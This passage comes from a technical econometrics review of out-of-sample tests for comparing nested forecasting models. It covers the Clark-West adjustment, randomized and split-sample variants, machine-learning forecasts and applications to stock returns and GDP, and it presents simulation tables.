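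If the added predictors are useful, the expected value of $w_t$ is still $Q$, the true reduction in MSPE, even with the noise. The test therefore remains one-sided and uses the usual normal critical values.

A larger $\phi$ brings the statistic closer to normal but makes $Q$ harder to detect. Pincheira, Hardy and Muñoz try setting the standard deviation of $\theta_t$ to 1, 2 and 4 percent of the standard deviation of the larger model's forecast errors. They also propose repeating the calculation with a second set of draws and averaging the two statistics, rescaled for the correlation between them.

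They simulated 2,000 data sets for each setting, estimated the models recursively, and iterated forecasts up to 30 periods ahead. The table gives rejection rates at the 10 percent level in an economy modelled on Clark and West's GDP design, with 450 observations for estimation and 450 for evaluation.

| Quarters ahead | Predictor | Clark-West | Wild, 1% noise, two sets of draws | Wild, 4% noise, one set |
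|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useless | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 12 | Useless | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 30 | Useless | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | Useful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | Useful | 86% | 81% | 32% |
| 30 | Useful | 29% | 16% | 12% |

The original test rejects too often at long horizons because its statistic varies too much. Under the null, the variance of the Clark-West statistic is 1.07 one quarter ahead but about 1.5 from 18 quarters onwards, compared with 1 for a standard normal variable. The variance of the wild version with the most noise stays close to 1 throughout. In an economy with more persistent series, and with only 90 observations for estimation and 90 for evaluation, the original test rejects a useless predictor 22 percent of the time at 30 periods. The wild versions reduce this rate to between 13 and 19 percent, which is still too high.

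Adding noise can greatly reduce power. At a horizon of twelve quarters, the version with the most noise detects the useful index 32 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the original test. Only a small part of this difference can come from the original test's excess rejections, since its size at that horizon is 13 percent. Averaged over all horizons, the heaviest noise lowers power from 65 to 42 percent in the GDP economy, but only from 55 to 49 percent in the one modelled on exchange rates and from 83 to 80 percent in the persistent one.

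The rule for choosing $\phi$ may explain part of this pattern. The multiplier $\theta_t$ has no units, but the rule bases its standard deviation on that of the forecast errors, which does have units. Measuring returns in percent rather than as decimals therefore makes the standard deviation of $\theta_t$ a hundred times as large. One-step errors have a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the GDP economy, 1.75 in the exchange-rate economy and 1 in the persistent one, and the power losses rank in the same order. Dividing the outcome by its standard deviation before running the test would avoid this dependence on units.

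The random draws can also change the test result for a given data set. Pincheira, Hardy and Muñoz used Chile's exchange rate to forecast the price of copper, with 4 percent noise and two sets of draws.

| Months ahead | Clark-West statistic | Wild statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.74 | −0.93 |
| 23 | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| 24 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| 25 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| 26 | 1.39 | −1.01 |

The original statistic hardly changes between forecasts 22 and 23 months ahead, which are nearly the same, but the wild statistic moves from clearly insignificant to significant at the 5 percent level. Its random draws are the most plausible reason. The wild test's proponents suggest using it as a warning when the original test rejects at a long horizon and the wild test does not, but that disagreement could equally come from the wild test's loss of power or from unlucky draws. The bootstrap needs more computation,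 but in Clark and West's year-ahead experiments it corrected most of the excess rejections without adding noise to the statistic.

### Comparing errors over different stretches

Pitarakis (2023), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, keeps the variance from vanishing without random numbers, by averaging the two models' squared errors over partly different periods. If the forecasts run from 1 to $P$, the comparison is

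$$\frac{1}{\ell_1}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_1}e_{1,t}^2-\frac{1}{\ell_2}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_2}e_{2,t}^2 .$$

With 100 forecasts, for instance, a researcher could average the benchmark's squared errors over all 100 and the larger model's over the first 90. Under the null the two models have the same errors at the true coefficients, but the two averages still differ because one of them includes ten more forecasts. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the shares of the forecasts used for the two models. If the errors are independent over time, the difference multiplied by $\sqrt P$ has a variance of approximately

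$$\text{var}(u^2)\,\frac{|\lambda_1-\lambda_2|}{\lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

This is zero only if the shares are equal. With $\lambda_1=1$, the fraction is 1 when $\lambda_2=0.5$ and 0.11 when $\lambda_2=0.9$. A useful predictor adds about the same amount to the difference in both cases, so the test is more powerful when the shares are close together. But if they are too close, estimation error starts to matter again.

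A second version averages the statistic over many values of $\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, letting $\lambda_1$ run from 0.8 to 1 gives about a fifth of the variance that $\lambda_1=1$ gives, which makes weak predictors easier to detect. Pitarakis also applies Clark and West's adjustment to both versions. In large samples, the adjustment leaves the distribution under the null unchanged and, for stationary predictors, doubles how far a useful predictor shifts the statistic.

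An earlier version of the paper, Pitarakis (2020), simulates an unpredictable return and one slow-moving predictor. The table gives sizes at the 10 percent level for a predictor that keeps 95 percent of its previous value each period. The new tests use $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.9$.

| Total observations | Diebold-Mariano | Clark-West | New test, unadjusted | New test, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
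| 250 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10.4% |

The adjusted version's size approaches 10 percent as the sample grows, while the Clark-West test remains conservative. The adjustment also improves power considerably. With 500 observations, a less persistent predictor and a coefficient of −2.25, it raises the rejection rate from 51 to 80 percent. The version that averages over many values of $\lambda_1$ typically adds at least another ten percentage points.

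Even so, Pitarakis reports that the averaged version and the Clark-West test have very similar power in most of these experiments. The Clark-West test also rejects the null less often when the added predictor is useless, so the simulations give little practical reason to switch for one-step forecasts. The new tests have a firmer theoretical basis, which covers several added predictors, volatile spells and predictors that are close to a random walk, but they need a robust standard error when volatility changes. In one setting with 1,000 observations, the adjusted test's size was 16.5 percent with the ordinary standard error and 11.8 percent with a robust one.

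The theory allows for volatile spells but requires the long-run variance of the errors to stay the same, and this requirement matters more here than for the Clark-West test. Under the null, the test in the example with 100 forecasts effectively checks whether errors were larger in the last ten periods than in the first ninety. Suppose the predictor is useless, but a crisis doubles the variance of the outcome from 1 to 2 in those last ten periods. The benchmark's MSPE will be about 1.1 and the larger model's about 1.0, because the larger model's average stops before the crisis. With normal errors, the statistic would typically be about 1.8, enough to reject at the 5 percent level. The test is therefore risky to use when the evaluation period ends in a crisis.

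### Models that may overlap

So far the larger model has always contained the benchmark. A two-sided test can also compare models that add different predictors, such as a news index and the output gap, to the same autoregression. If both predictors are useful, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is approximately normal. But if both are useless, the two models are identical at the true coefficients, and the variance of the difference in their losses is zero, as it is for nested models. A researcher cannot know in advance which case applies.

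Econometricians call such models overlapping, and nested models are a special case. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, propose a single test that works either way. They start from the Diebold-Mariano statistic and add random noise to its numerator and denominator:

$$\frac{\sqrt P\,\bar d+\eta\,\sqrt P\,\bar a}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_d^2+\eta^2\,\overline{a^2}}} .$$

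The $a_t$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, $\bar a$ is their average and $\overline{a^2}$ is the average of their squares. $\hat\sigma_d^2$ is the autocorrelation-consistent variance of the difference in losses. If the models differ, $\hat\sigma_d^2$ is large compared with $\eta^2$ and the statistic is close to the ordinary one. If they coincide, the terms from the data shrink faster than $\eta$, leaving the noise divided by its own standard deviation. This ratio is also standard normal.

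A larger $\eta$ helps control the test's size but lowers its power, so Corradi and colleagues derive a formula that uses the data to balance the two. The formula gives a smaller $\eta$ as the sample grows. In the wild test, by contrast, the multiplier's relative noise is the same at every sample size.

The simulations compare two models, each with a different predictor. In the simulated economy, the outcome also depends on its own past value, which both models omit. The table gives rejection rates at the 5 percent level from 2,500 data sets, with 100 observations for the first estimation. Both tests use autocorrelation-consistent standard errors.

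| Case | Forecasts | Diebold-Mariano | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predictors useless | 100 | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Both predictors useless | 300 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Both equally useful | 100 | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Both equally useful | 300 | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Only one useful | 100 | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Only one useful | 300 | 100% | 98.8% |

The new test's rejection rate stays closer to 5 percent when the models are equally good, though the improvement is modest when both predictors are useful. The test loses a fair amount of power with 100 forecasts but almost none with 300. These experiments use a very strong predictor, so with a weak one the loss could persist in larger samples. For nested models, the one-sided Clark-West test remains the more natural choice.

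As with the wild test, the result depends partly on the draws. Corradi and colleagues note that if the models coincide and many researchers test the same data at the 5 percent level, about 5 percent of them will reject and 95 percent will not. They expect this to matter in practice only when the p-value is close to the threshold. They also describe a stricter rule: repeat the test with several independent sets of draws and reject only if every repetition rejects. With three sets, the false rejection rate for models that coincide falls from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent, but the test loses some power when the models are close to coinciding. Trying new draws until the test rejects would instead raise the false rejection rate, to about one half after fourteen attempts. A researcher who uses a randomized test should therefore fix the random seed before looking at the results, and report it.

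## When the larger model is a machine-learning model

The theory and simulations above assume linear regressions, estimated by least squares, with a few added predictors. Researchers also report the Clark-West statistic for lasso, random forests and neural networks. Whether 1.282 is still a sensible cut-off for these methods depends on how the two models are related and how the researcher trained them.

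### Nested information and nested rules

Suppose a researcher compares a machine-learning model that uses past inflation and a news index with an autoregression that uses only past inflation. The information is nested, because the larger model has all the benchmark's predictors and one more. But the proof that added predictors cannot hurt in population requires nested prediction rules, meaning that the larger model can reproduce any forecast the benchmark can make. Quaini (2026) notes in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* that nested information does not imply nested rules.

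A decision tree, for example, sorts months into groups and forecasts the average outcome of each group. Suppose the autoregression's forecasts are the best possible and spread evenly between 0 and 8 percent, while the tree has four groups, each two points wide. The tree's forecast is then up to one point away from the autoregression's, which adds $2^2/12$, or 0.33, to the tree's MSPE. More data would not help, because four groups cannot reproduce a straight line. The tree can therefore forecast worse than the autoregression even in population, despite having more information.

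The Clark-West adjustment happens to handle this case. The tree's misses are unrelated to the autoregression's errors, so the adjustment term is also 0.33 and the expected adjusted difference is zero. This holds for any learner, as long as nothing in the larger model's information predicts the benchmark's errors. With a flexible learner, that condition is effectively the null hypothesis, and it is stronger than $\gamma = 0$. It is false if the news index is useful, but also if inflation depends on its own past in a nonlinear way that the autoregression misses.

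### A machine-learned index in a linear regression

The test fits best when the machine learning happens before the forecasting regression, as with Kwon and colleagues' news index. The two inflation equations are linear and differ by a single coefficient, however complicated the language model behind the index is. The one-sided test and the usual critical values therefore apply as they would if the added predictor were a dividend-price ratio.

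This requires that the researcher did not fit the index to the outcome using the same estimation data. Suppose the researcher regresses 120 months of inflation on 30 useless word counts and calls the fitted values an index. The index explains about a quarter of the variation in inflation by chance. A second regression of inflation on the index over the same months gives it a coefficient of exactly 1, because least squares has already chosen the best weights. The forecasts then contain the noise of 30 estimated coefficients, although the final equation appears to add only one. Training the index on earlier data avoids this problem, because the second regression can then give a useless index a coefficient near zero.

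### Estimated factors as added predictors

Another way to condense many series is to estimate the few common factors behind them. Morico and Stauskas (2025) do this in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* by averaging groups of series. The Federal Reserve's FRED-MD database, for example, has 128 monthly US series in eight groups, such as prices, housing and the labour market, and the average of each group becomes a predictor. If each series combines common factors with noise that is unrelated across series and has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 16 series reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.25.

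Eight averages may be more than necessary, since earlier studies of such databases estimated anywhere from two to seven factors. The surplus averages contain mostly noise. Morico and Stauskas studied four test statistics based on Pitarakis's idea of comparing errors over different stretches of time. They show that, even with surplus averages, the statistics have the same normal distribution in large samples as if the researcher had observed the factors directly, whatever the ratio of series to months. The same is true of versions with the Clark-West adjustment.

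The surplus averages are harmless because these tests get their variance from fluctuations in the squared errors, $u^2 - \sigma^2$, which are large compared with the noise from estimating a few useless coefficients. In Clark and McCracken's tests, that estimation noise is the only source of variation under the null. Stauskas and Westerlund found in 2022 that the critical values of such tests depend on the number of averages, which the researcher knows, and not on the true number of factors.

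Because of the larger variance, the smallest coefficient that the newer tests can detect shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size. Halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary t-test. The theory assumes one-step forecasts, a constant error variance, and noise in the individual series that is independent of the outcome's errors.

### The same learner with and without the feature

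A more direct way to test a feature in a machine-learning model is to train the model twice, with and without the feature. Both versions are then the same type of model, but the Clark-West statistic can still be misleading.

Suppose the feature is useless, so that the best possible forecast, $m$, is the same with or without it. The two fitted models miss this forecast by $v_1 = f_1 - m$ and $v_2 = f_2 - m$. If the outcome's remaining error is unrelated to both, the expected adjusted difference is

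$$2\left(E[v_1^2]-E[v_1v_2]\right).$$

With least squares and a correctly specified benchmark, the larger model's forecast error is roughly the benchmark's error plus an unrelated part, so the difference between the two terms is close to zero. This is not guaranteed with other learners. The table shows three cases with a useless feature.

| Case | Raw difference | Adjustment term | Adjusted difference |
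|---|---|---|---|
| Two neural networks with independent random starts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ridge regression, with a copy of an existing predictor added | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| The larger model gets a heavier penalty | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.08 |

In the first case, training starts from random weights, so each network's forecasts have their own noise, with a variance of 0.05. The networks are equally accurate, yet the adjusted difference is positive whichever one the researcher calls the benchmark, as with non-nested models. The adjustment is meant to remove noise that only the larger model has, but here the benchmark has noise too. Averaging the forecasts of many networks reduces this noise.

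The ridge example has no estimation noise. Suppose the true coefficient on a predictor with a variance of 1 is also 1, and the researcher minimizes the mean squared error plus the sum of squared coefficients. Ridge then shrinks the coefficient to 0.50. If the researcher adds an exact copy of the predictor, ridge splits the effect between the two. Splitting the effect lowers the sum of squared coefficients, so the total effect rises to 0.67. The forecasts improve even though the copy contains no new information. Least squares would not produce this gain, and neither would ridge if the penalty faded as the sample grew. Quaini mentions penalties that do not fade as one reason training and evaluation can have different objectives even when both use squared error.

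Tuning can push the statistic in the other direction. Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that forecasts best on held-out parts of the estimation data. A useless feature adds noise, which may lead to a heavier penalty on every coefficient. Suppose the coefficient on a useful predictor should be 1, but is 0.8 in the benchmark and 0.6 in the larger model. The expected adjusted difference is then −0.08, which would hide a modest contribution from a useful feature.

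One check is to replace the feature with an artificial series that behaves similarly over time but has no connection to the outcome. The researcher retrains and retunes the larger model many times, each time with a new artificial series, and compares the actual Clark-West statistic with the statistics from these runs. If the artificial series often produce values above 1.282, the normal cut-off is too low.

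### A new learner with new features

Researchers often compare a simple benchmark with a complex learner that also has new features. *Ultimate Forward Rate Prediction and its Application to Bond Yield Forecasting* (2026) uses the Clark-West test to judge whether complex models of bond yields outperform a naive benchmark, such as the historical mean. A rejection is evidence that something in the complex model predicts the benchmark's errors, but the new features may contribute little to that prediction.

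In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019) distinguish four possible sources of machine learning's gains: nonlinearity, regularization (penalties and similar devices), cross-validation and a different loss function. Each can change the forecasts without new data.

The choice of learner can greatly affect how useful a set of features appears. In *Electricity Market Predictability*, Cai, Li and Wang (2025) forecast daily electricity price changes in Singapore with 15 models and 619 features. Their best single model, a form of boosted trees, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 37.9 percent against a benchmark based on the lagged price. Tree-based models did best as a group, penalized linear regressions did worse and least squares did worst.

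To separate the two effects, a researcher needs four sets of forecasts. The MSPEs below are invented.

| Learner | Past inflation only | Past inflation and news |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The random forest with news improves on the autoregression by 10 percent, but it would have improved on it by 8 percent without news. News accounts for only one or two points of the gain, depending on the learner. The comparisons within each row measure what the news index adds. They can differ greatly from each other, for instance if news matters only when inflation is already high, because a forest can detect that pattern more flexibly than a linear regression, which misses it.

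The bond-yield paper reports the test's significance only when the out-of-sample R-squared is positive. This makes false positives rarer, but it also leaves out cases like the Swiss franc, where the predictors seemed informative but the model had the higher MSPE. A researcher who wants to know whether the predictors are informative should report the statistic whether or not the R-squared is positive.

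### What shrinkage does to the statistic

The exchange-rate example also shows how a penalty affects the numbers when the benchmark always forecasts zero. Suppose Clark and West had halved every forecast for the Swiss franc, as a ridge penalty might.

| Swiss franc | Original forecasts | Halved forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment term | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Raw difference in MSPE | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.90 | 0.45 |
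| Clark-West statistic | 1.88 | 1.88 |

Halving the forecasts would have turned a small loss of accuracy into a gain of about 1.7 percent. The Clark-West statistic would have stayed the same, but half the adjusted difference would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.23, even though interest rates contained the same information. It would therefore no longer estimate $Q$, the gain with known coefficients. For a penalized model, this estimate of $Q$ is generally too low.

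Lasso can remove a predictor altogether because it penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose the benchmark is a constant zero or a least-squares regression, and the researcher applies lasso only to the added predictors. Whenever lasso selects none of them, the two forecasts are identical and the adjusted difference for that date is zero.

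If lasso selects a predictor in only 60 of 240 months, the other 180 months contribute zeros that reduce both the average and the standard error, and the statistic is about what the 60 months alone would give. The normal approximation then rests on 60 forecasts, which probably fall close together in time. If lasso never selects a predictor, the statistic is zero divided by zero. Some software may report this as zero, but the researcher could not run the test, and the result should not count as a failure to reject.

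This can happen often. In one of Quaini's experiments, a cautious formula for the penalty, used with 500 training observations, produced so many forecasts of zero that only 46 of 1,000 test statistics could be computed with 32 predictors, and only one with 256. When the null is true, a lasso that works well should select no predictors, which leaves nothing to test. Researchers should report how many forecasts differed from the benchmark's.

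### Two conditions for ordinary standard errors

Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, address the more basic question of when errors in a machine-learning model's forecasts are small enough to ignore. They give two main conditions under which the average out-of-sample loss is approximately normal with the usual standard error.

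The first is that the loss score, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's coefficients, has a mean of zero at the coefficients the learner is converging to. Small errors in the coefficients then barely change the expected loss. This condition holds when the researcher trains and evaluates the model on the same loss, and in some other cases.

The second condition is a fast learning rate. If $f$ is the learner's forecast and $f^*$ the one it is converging to, then

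$$\sqrt P\;E\left[(f-f^*)^2\right] \to 0 .$$

When $P$ and $R$ grow together, the squared gap must therefore shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. Least squares with a few predictors easily meets this condition, since its squared gap shrinks in proportion to $1/R$. Escanciano and Parra's proof also requires some technical conditions and covers models that the researcher estimates once and does not update as the forecasts move forward.

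Their example of what happens without a fast rate is a linear model that meets the first condition. The outcome is $f^*$ plus a normal error $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If the learner's forecast misses $f^*$ by $a$, its squared error is

$$(\varepsilon-a)^2=\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon a+a^2 .$$

The last two terms are the effect of estimation error. Let $r^2$ be the average of $a^2$ over the $P$ forecasts. Averaging the two terms and multiplying by $\sqrt P$, the usual scaling for a test, gives a normal variable with

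$$\text{mean } \sqrt P\,r^2, \qquad \text{variance } 4\sigma^2r^2 .$$

As the learner improves, $r^2$ approaches zero and the variance disappears. The mean may not, because $\sqrt P$ is growing. Without favourable conditions, such as only a few relevant predictors that are not too strongly correlated, the typical rate for lasso with $p$ predictors is

$$r^2 \approx \|\theta\|_1\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{R}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt P\,r^2 \approx \|\theta\|_1\sqrt{\frac{P\log p}{R}},$$

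where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the true coefficients' absolute values. If $P = R$ and the number of predictors grows with the sample, the second expression grows without bound.

Suppose $\|\theta\|_1$ and $\sigma^2$ are 1, $p = R = P$, and the approximation is exact. With 1,000 observations in each part, $r^2$ is 0.083 and the mean is 2.6. With a million, $r^2$ falls to 0.004 but the mean rises to 3.7. The random variation that the standard error measures has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 in both cases. The forecasts are much better in the larger sample, but a confidence interval for the learner's population MSPE is further off relative to its width. Escanciano and Parra also show that another learner would not solve the problem in general, because no method can beat this rate for every set of coefficients of a given total size.

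They checked the theory by simulating lasso regressions with as many predictors as observations. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent confidence intervals for the population MSPE contained the true value.

| Predictors that matter | Total observations | Equal split | 80% training, 20% testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 37.4% |
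| 15, all predictors highly correlated | 1,000 | 46.6% | 82.4% |
| 15, all predictors highly correlated | 6,000 | 0.4% | 16.8% |

In the May 2025 revision of the paper, Escanciano and Parra recommend using 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing. Moving from an equal split to 80–20 halves $\sqrt{P/R}$ in the formula above, which halves the distortion. The 80–20 split works well when five predictors matter, but it cannot compensate for a slow learning rate.

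### When training and evaluation losses differ

Quaini deals with cases where the first condition fails. Suppose a bank trains a model to forecast the probability of a default by minimizing squared error, but evaluates it with a loss that counts errors five times as heavily when a default occurs:

$$\ell(y,p)=(1+4y)(y-p)^2 .$$

If the true probability is 0.25, a forecast of 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.750. A forecast of 0.27 has a lower expected loss, 0.721, because the evaluation is biased towards high forecasts. A model whose estimation error pushes its probabilities upwards will therefore look better than it should. The effect is proportional to the error rather than its square, so it shrinks much more slowly as the training sample grows.

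The correction adds a term to each model's loss:

$$\ell(y,p)+A(p)(y-p), \qquad A(p)=-8p(1-p).$$

$A(p)$ is the slope of the expected loss when $p$ is the true probability. If the forecast is right, the added term averages zero, so it doesn't change the quantity being compared. If the forecast is slightly wrong, the term offsets the change in the loss. For the forecast of 0.27, it averages +0.032, which brings the total to 0.752, close to the correct 0.750. For other losses, the researcher may have to estimate the slope with a second model, which introduces some error. Unlike Escanciano and Parra's proof, Quaini's theory allows the researcher to re-estimate both models at every forecast date.

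In the lasso simulations, each of two models uses a different signal, and Quaini compares their squared errors only in one state of the economy. The first signal's effect is 0.9 in that state, but a lasso without an interaction term estimates the average effect over both states, which is 0.3. The penalty pulls the estimate below 0.3, which makes the first model look worse than it would with its population coefficients. With those coefficients the two models are equally accurate, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level should reject 5 percent of the time. The table gives the actual rejection rates for 1,000 forecasts, with five rounds of training and penalties chosen by cross-validation.

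| Training observations | Predictors | Uncorrected | Uncorrected, bootstrap | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32 | 54.9% | 49.9% | 9.9% |
| 500 | 256 | 80.5% | 74.9% | 13.2% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 33.9% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 256 | 53.6% | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 20.9% | 19.6% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 256 | 31.8% | 29.2% | 6.4% |

The bootstrap barely helps because it resamples the losses without retraining the models, so the bias from the penalty stays in every resample. The correction works much better, but its performance depends on how the researcher chooses the penalty. When Quaini used an information criterion instead of cross-validation, with 256 predictors and 1,000 training observations, the corrected test rejected 47.1 percent of the time and the uncorrected test 44.4 percent.

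The neural-network simulations use the default-style loss above and small networks with two hidden layers.

| Forecasts | Training observations | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8.8% | 7.3% |

The uncorrected test does worse with more forecasts and better with more training data, which fits Escanciano and Parra's advice on splitting the sample. The correction can also reduce power. When critical values were set to give each test a size of exactly 5 percent, the uncorrected test rejected the null hypothesis 30.5 percent of the time against one alternative, and the corrected test rejected it 17.8 percent of the time.

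### When both models converge on the same forecast

These simulations compare two different forecasts that happen to be equally accurate. Under the Clark-West null, by contrast, the added feature is useless, so both models should converge on the same forecast and the variance of the loss difference goes to zero, as it does for nested regressions.

Training and evaluating on the same loss removes the need for Quaini's correction but does not solve this problem. Escanciano and Parra's two conditions ensure that estimation error is small compared with the ordinary sampling variation in the losses. Under the nested null, that variation cancels out of the comparison, leaving only estimation error, however small.

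Quaini illustrates this with a model that could hardly be simpler. The predictor $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is normal and unrelated to it. The benchmark forecasts zero, and the larger model forecasts $\hat\beta x$, with $\hat\beta$ estimated once by least squares. Both training and evaluation use squared error, and the learning rate is fast. Yet the Diebold-Mariano statistic converges to

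$$\text{sign}(A)\,B-\tfrac12\sqrt{P/R}\;|A| ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are independent standard normal variables. $A$ comes from the training data and $B$ from the evaluation data. The first term is standard normal, but the second is never positive. With $P = R$, the statistic has a mean of −0.40, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects only about 2.5 percent of the time. Four times as many forecasts would double the bias.

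In this example the Clark-West adjustment removes exactly the second term. The squared gap between the forecasts is $\hat\beta^2$ at every date, and adding it back leaves $2\hat\beta xy$, whose t-statistic converges to $\text{sign}(A)\,B$. This agrees with Clark and McCracken's result for the fixed scheme.

When the benchmark forecast is zero and the outcome is unpredictable, the adjusted difference has an expected value of zero, even if the other forecast comes from a neural network. Escanciano and Parra use this result to build a version of the Clark-West test for high-dimensional models that the researcher trains only once. They require a learner whose forecasts are never all exactly zero, so they prefer ridge to lasso.

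In their simulations, ridge uses 30 past values of the series, their squares, cubes and fourth powers, and the product of each pair, about 555 predictors in all. The table gives rejection rates at the 5 percent level with 1,000 observations. The last column is for a test that checks only for correlation between the series and its own past.

| Simulated series | Least squares, equal split | Ridge, equal split | Ridge, 80–20 split | Autocorrelation test |
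|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable, with changing volatility | 5.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Linear dependence on the last value | 34.6% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Mainly nonlinear dependence | 29.4% | 32.6% | 25.0% | 0.2% |

With ridge, the test's size stays close to 5 percent despite the many predictors. An equal split gives the ridge-based test more power than an 80–20 split, so Escanciano and Parra recommend an equal split for this test and 80–20 for confidence intervals. The simple autocorrelation test is far better at detecting linear dependence but misses nonlinear dependence.

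In real data, the result can depend heavily on the split. Escanciano and Parra applied the ridge test to twelve exchange-rate series, six daily and six at one-minute intervals. The test rejected at the 5 percent level for three series with an equal split, but for only one, the pound against the Canadian dollar, with an 80–20 split. For the Hong Kong dollar, moving from the equal split to 80–20 raised the ridge p-value from 0.04 to 0.45 and lowered the least-squares p-value from 0.57 to 0.03. With so many tests, some of these rejections are probably due to chance.

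When the benchmark is a trained model, its errors enter the product, as in the example of the two neural networks, and the argument for a zero benchmark no longer applies. A researcher can then use a bootstrap that generates outcomes from the benchmark and retrains and retunes both models on every artificial sample. If that takes too much computing, the researcher can turn the feature into an index and add it to a linear regression. This allows a test with known properties, but it will miss any nonlinear contribution.

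## Studies on historical data with numerical predictors

Clark and West designed their test for simpler comparisons, between linear regressions with a few numerical predictors. Their paper includes two such comparisons on real data, one for stock returns and one for economic growth, and the adjustment changes the conclusion in both.

### Stock returns and GDP growth

The stock-return application introduced at the start uses 120 months of data for the first estimation and has 492 forecasts from 1964 to 2004. The other application forecasts quarterly GDP growth. Its benchmark uses only the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model adds four lags of the Chicago Fed's activity index. The first estimation uses 67 quarters, ending in 1984, and the 80 forecasts run from 1985 to 2004. The table gives Clark and West's results.

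| Application | Scheme | Benchmark MSPE | Larger model's MSPE | Adjustment term | Unadjusted t-statistic | Clark-West statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | Rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.67 | −2.00 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns | Recursive | 18.91 | 19.14 | 0.68 | −0.63 | 1.17 |
| GDP growth | Rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 2.07 |
| GDP growth | Recursive | 3.80 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 2.07 |

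Under the rolling scheme, the larger model had the higher MSPE in both applications. Without the adjustment, the dividend-price ratio appears to make the forecast worse, since a two-sided test would reject equal MSPE at the 5 percent level in the benchmark's favour. The activity index appears not to improve the forecast.

The adjustment compares the increase in MSPE over the benchmark with the increase expected if the added predictors were useless. The dividend model's MSPE was 0.66 above the benchmark's, and the squared gap between the two forecasts averaged 0.67, so estimation noise can explain the whole increase. For GDP, the squared gap averaged 1.09, so the larger model's MSPE should have been about that far above the benchmark's if the activity index were useless. It was only 0.04 above.

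The published GDP result has a significant Clark-West statistic but a negative out-of-sample R-squared, about −1 percent. Clark and West read the result as "strong evidence" that the index helps predict growth. Halving the adjusted difference suggests that the index lowered the MSPE by about 0.52 and that estimating its coefficients raised it by about 0.57.

A forecaster could have used this information by taking a simple average of the two forecasts, which doesn't require knowing the true coefficients. The average's MSPE is the mean of the two forecasts' MSPEs minus a quarter of the adjustment term. This comes to 3.64 for GDP, 6 percent below the benchmark's MSPE, and 19.08 for stock returns, still above the benchmark's.

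The estimation noise in the GDP model was large partly because growth was more volatile before 1985. Clark and West's GDP simulation, based on data from 1967 to 2004, has an error variance of 10.5, while the benchmark's MSPE after 1985 was 3.9. Estimating four extra coefficients from 67 quarters adds roughly $4/67$ of the error variance to the MSPE. That is 0.63 with the higher variance, close to the 0.57 above, but only 0.23 with the lower one. The index model therefore lost narrowly because its coefficients were estimated on data from a more volatile period.

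The stock-return results are much less certain. Half the adjusted difference estimates how much dividends would improve the forecast if the coefficients were known, which should not depend on the estimation scheme if the relationship is stable. The estimate is 0.005 under the rolling scheme and 0.23 under the recursive one, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.19, so even 41 years of monthly forecasts are not enough to distinguish a useless predictor from a modestly useful one.

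### How finance came to report both measures

Dividends are only one of many variables that economists have used to predict the equity premium, the return on stocks in excess of the interest rate. Goyal and Welch's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* lists others, including earnings-price ratios, interest rates, share issuance and ratios based on consumption. Papers typically reported a good in-sample fit. Goyal and Welch tested the variables out of sample and found that none would have helped an investor predict the premium better than its historical average did.

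This finding, published in 2008, is about the forecasts an investor could have made, so it does not rule out predictive content in the population. Clark and West cite a 2003 study by the same two economists as an example of comparing the unadjusted statistic with normal critical values. That procedure rarely detected a weak predictor in Clark and West's simulations.

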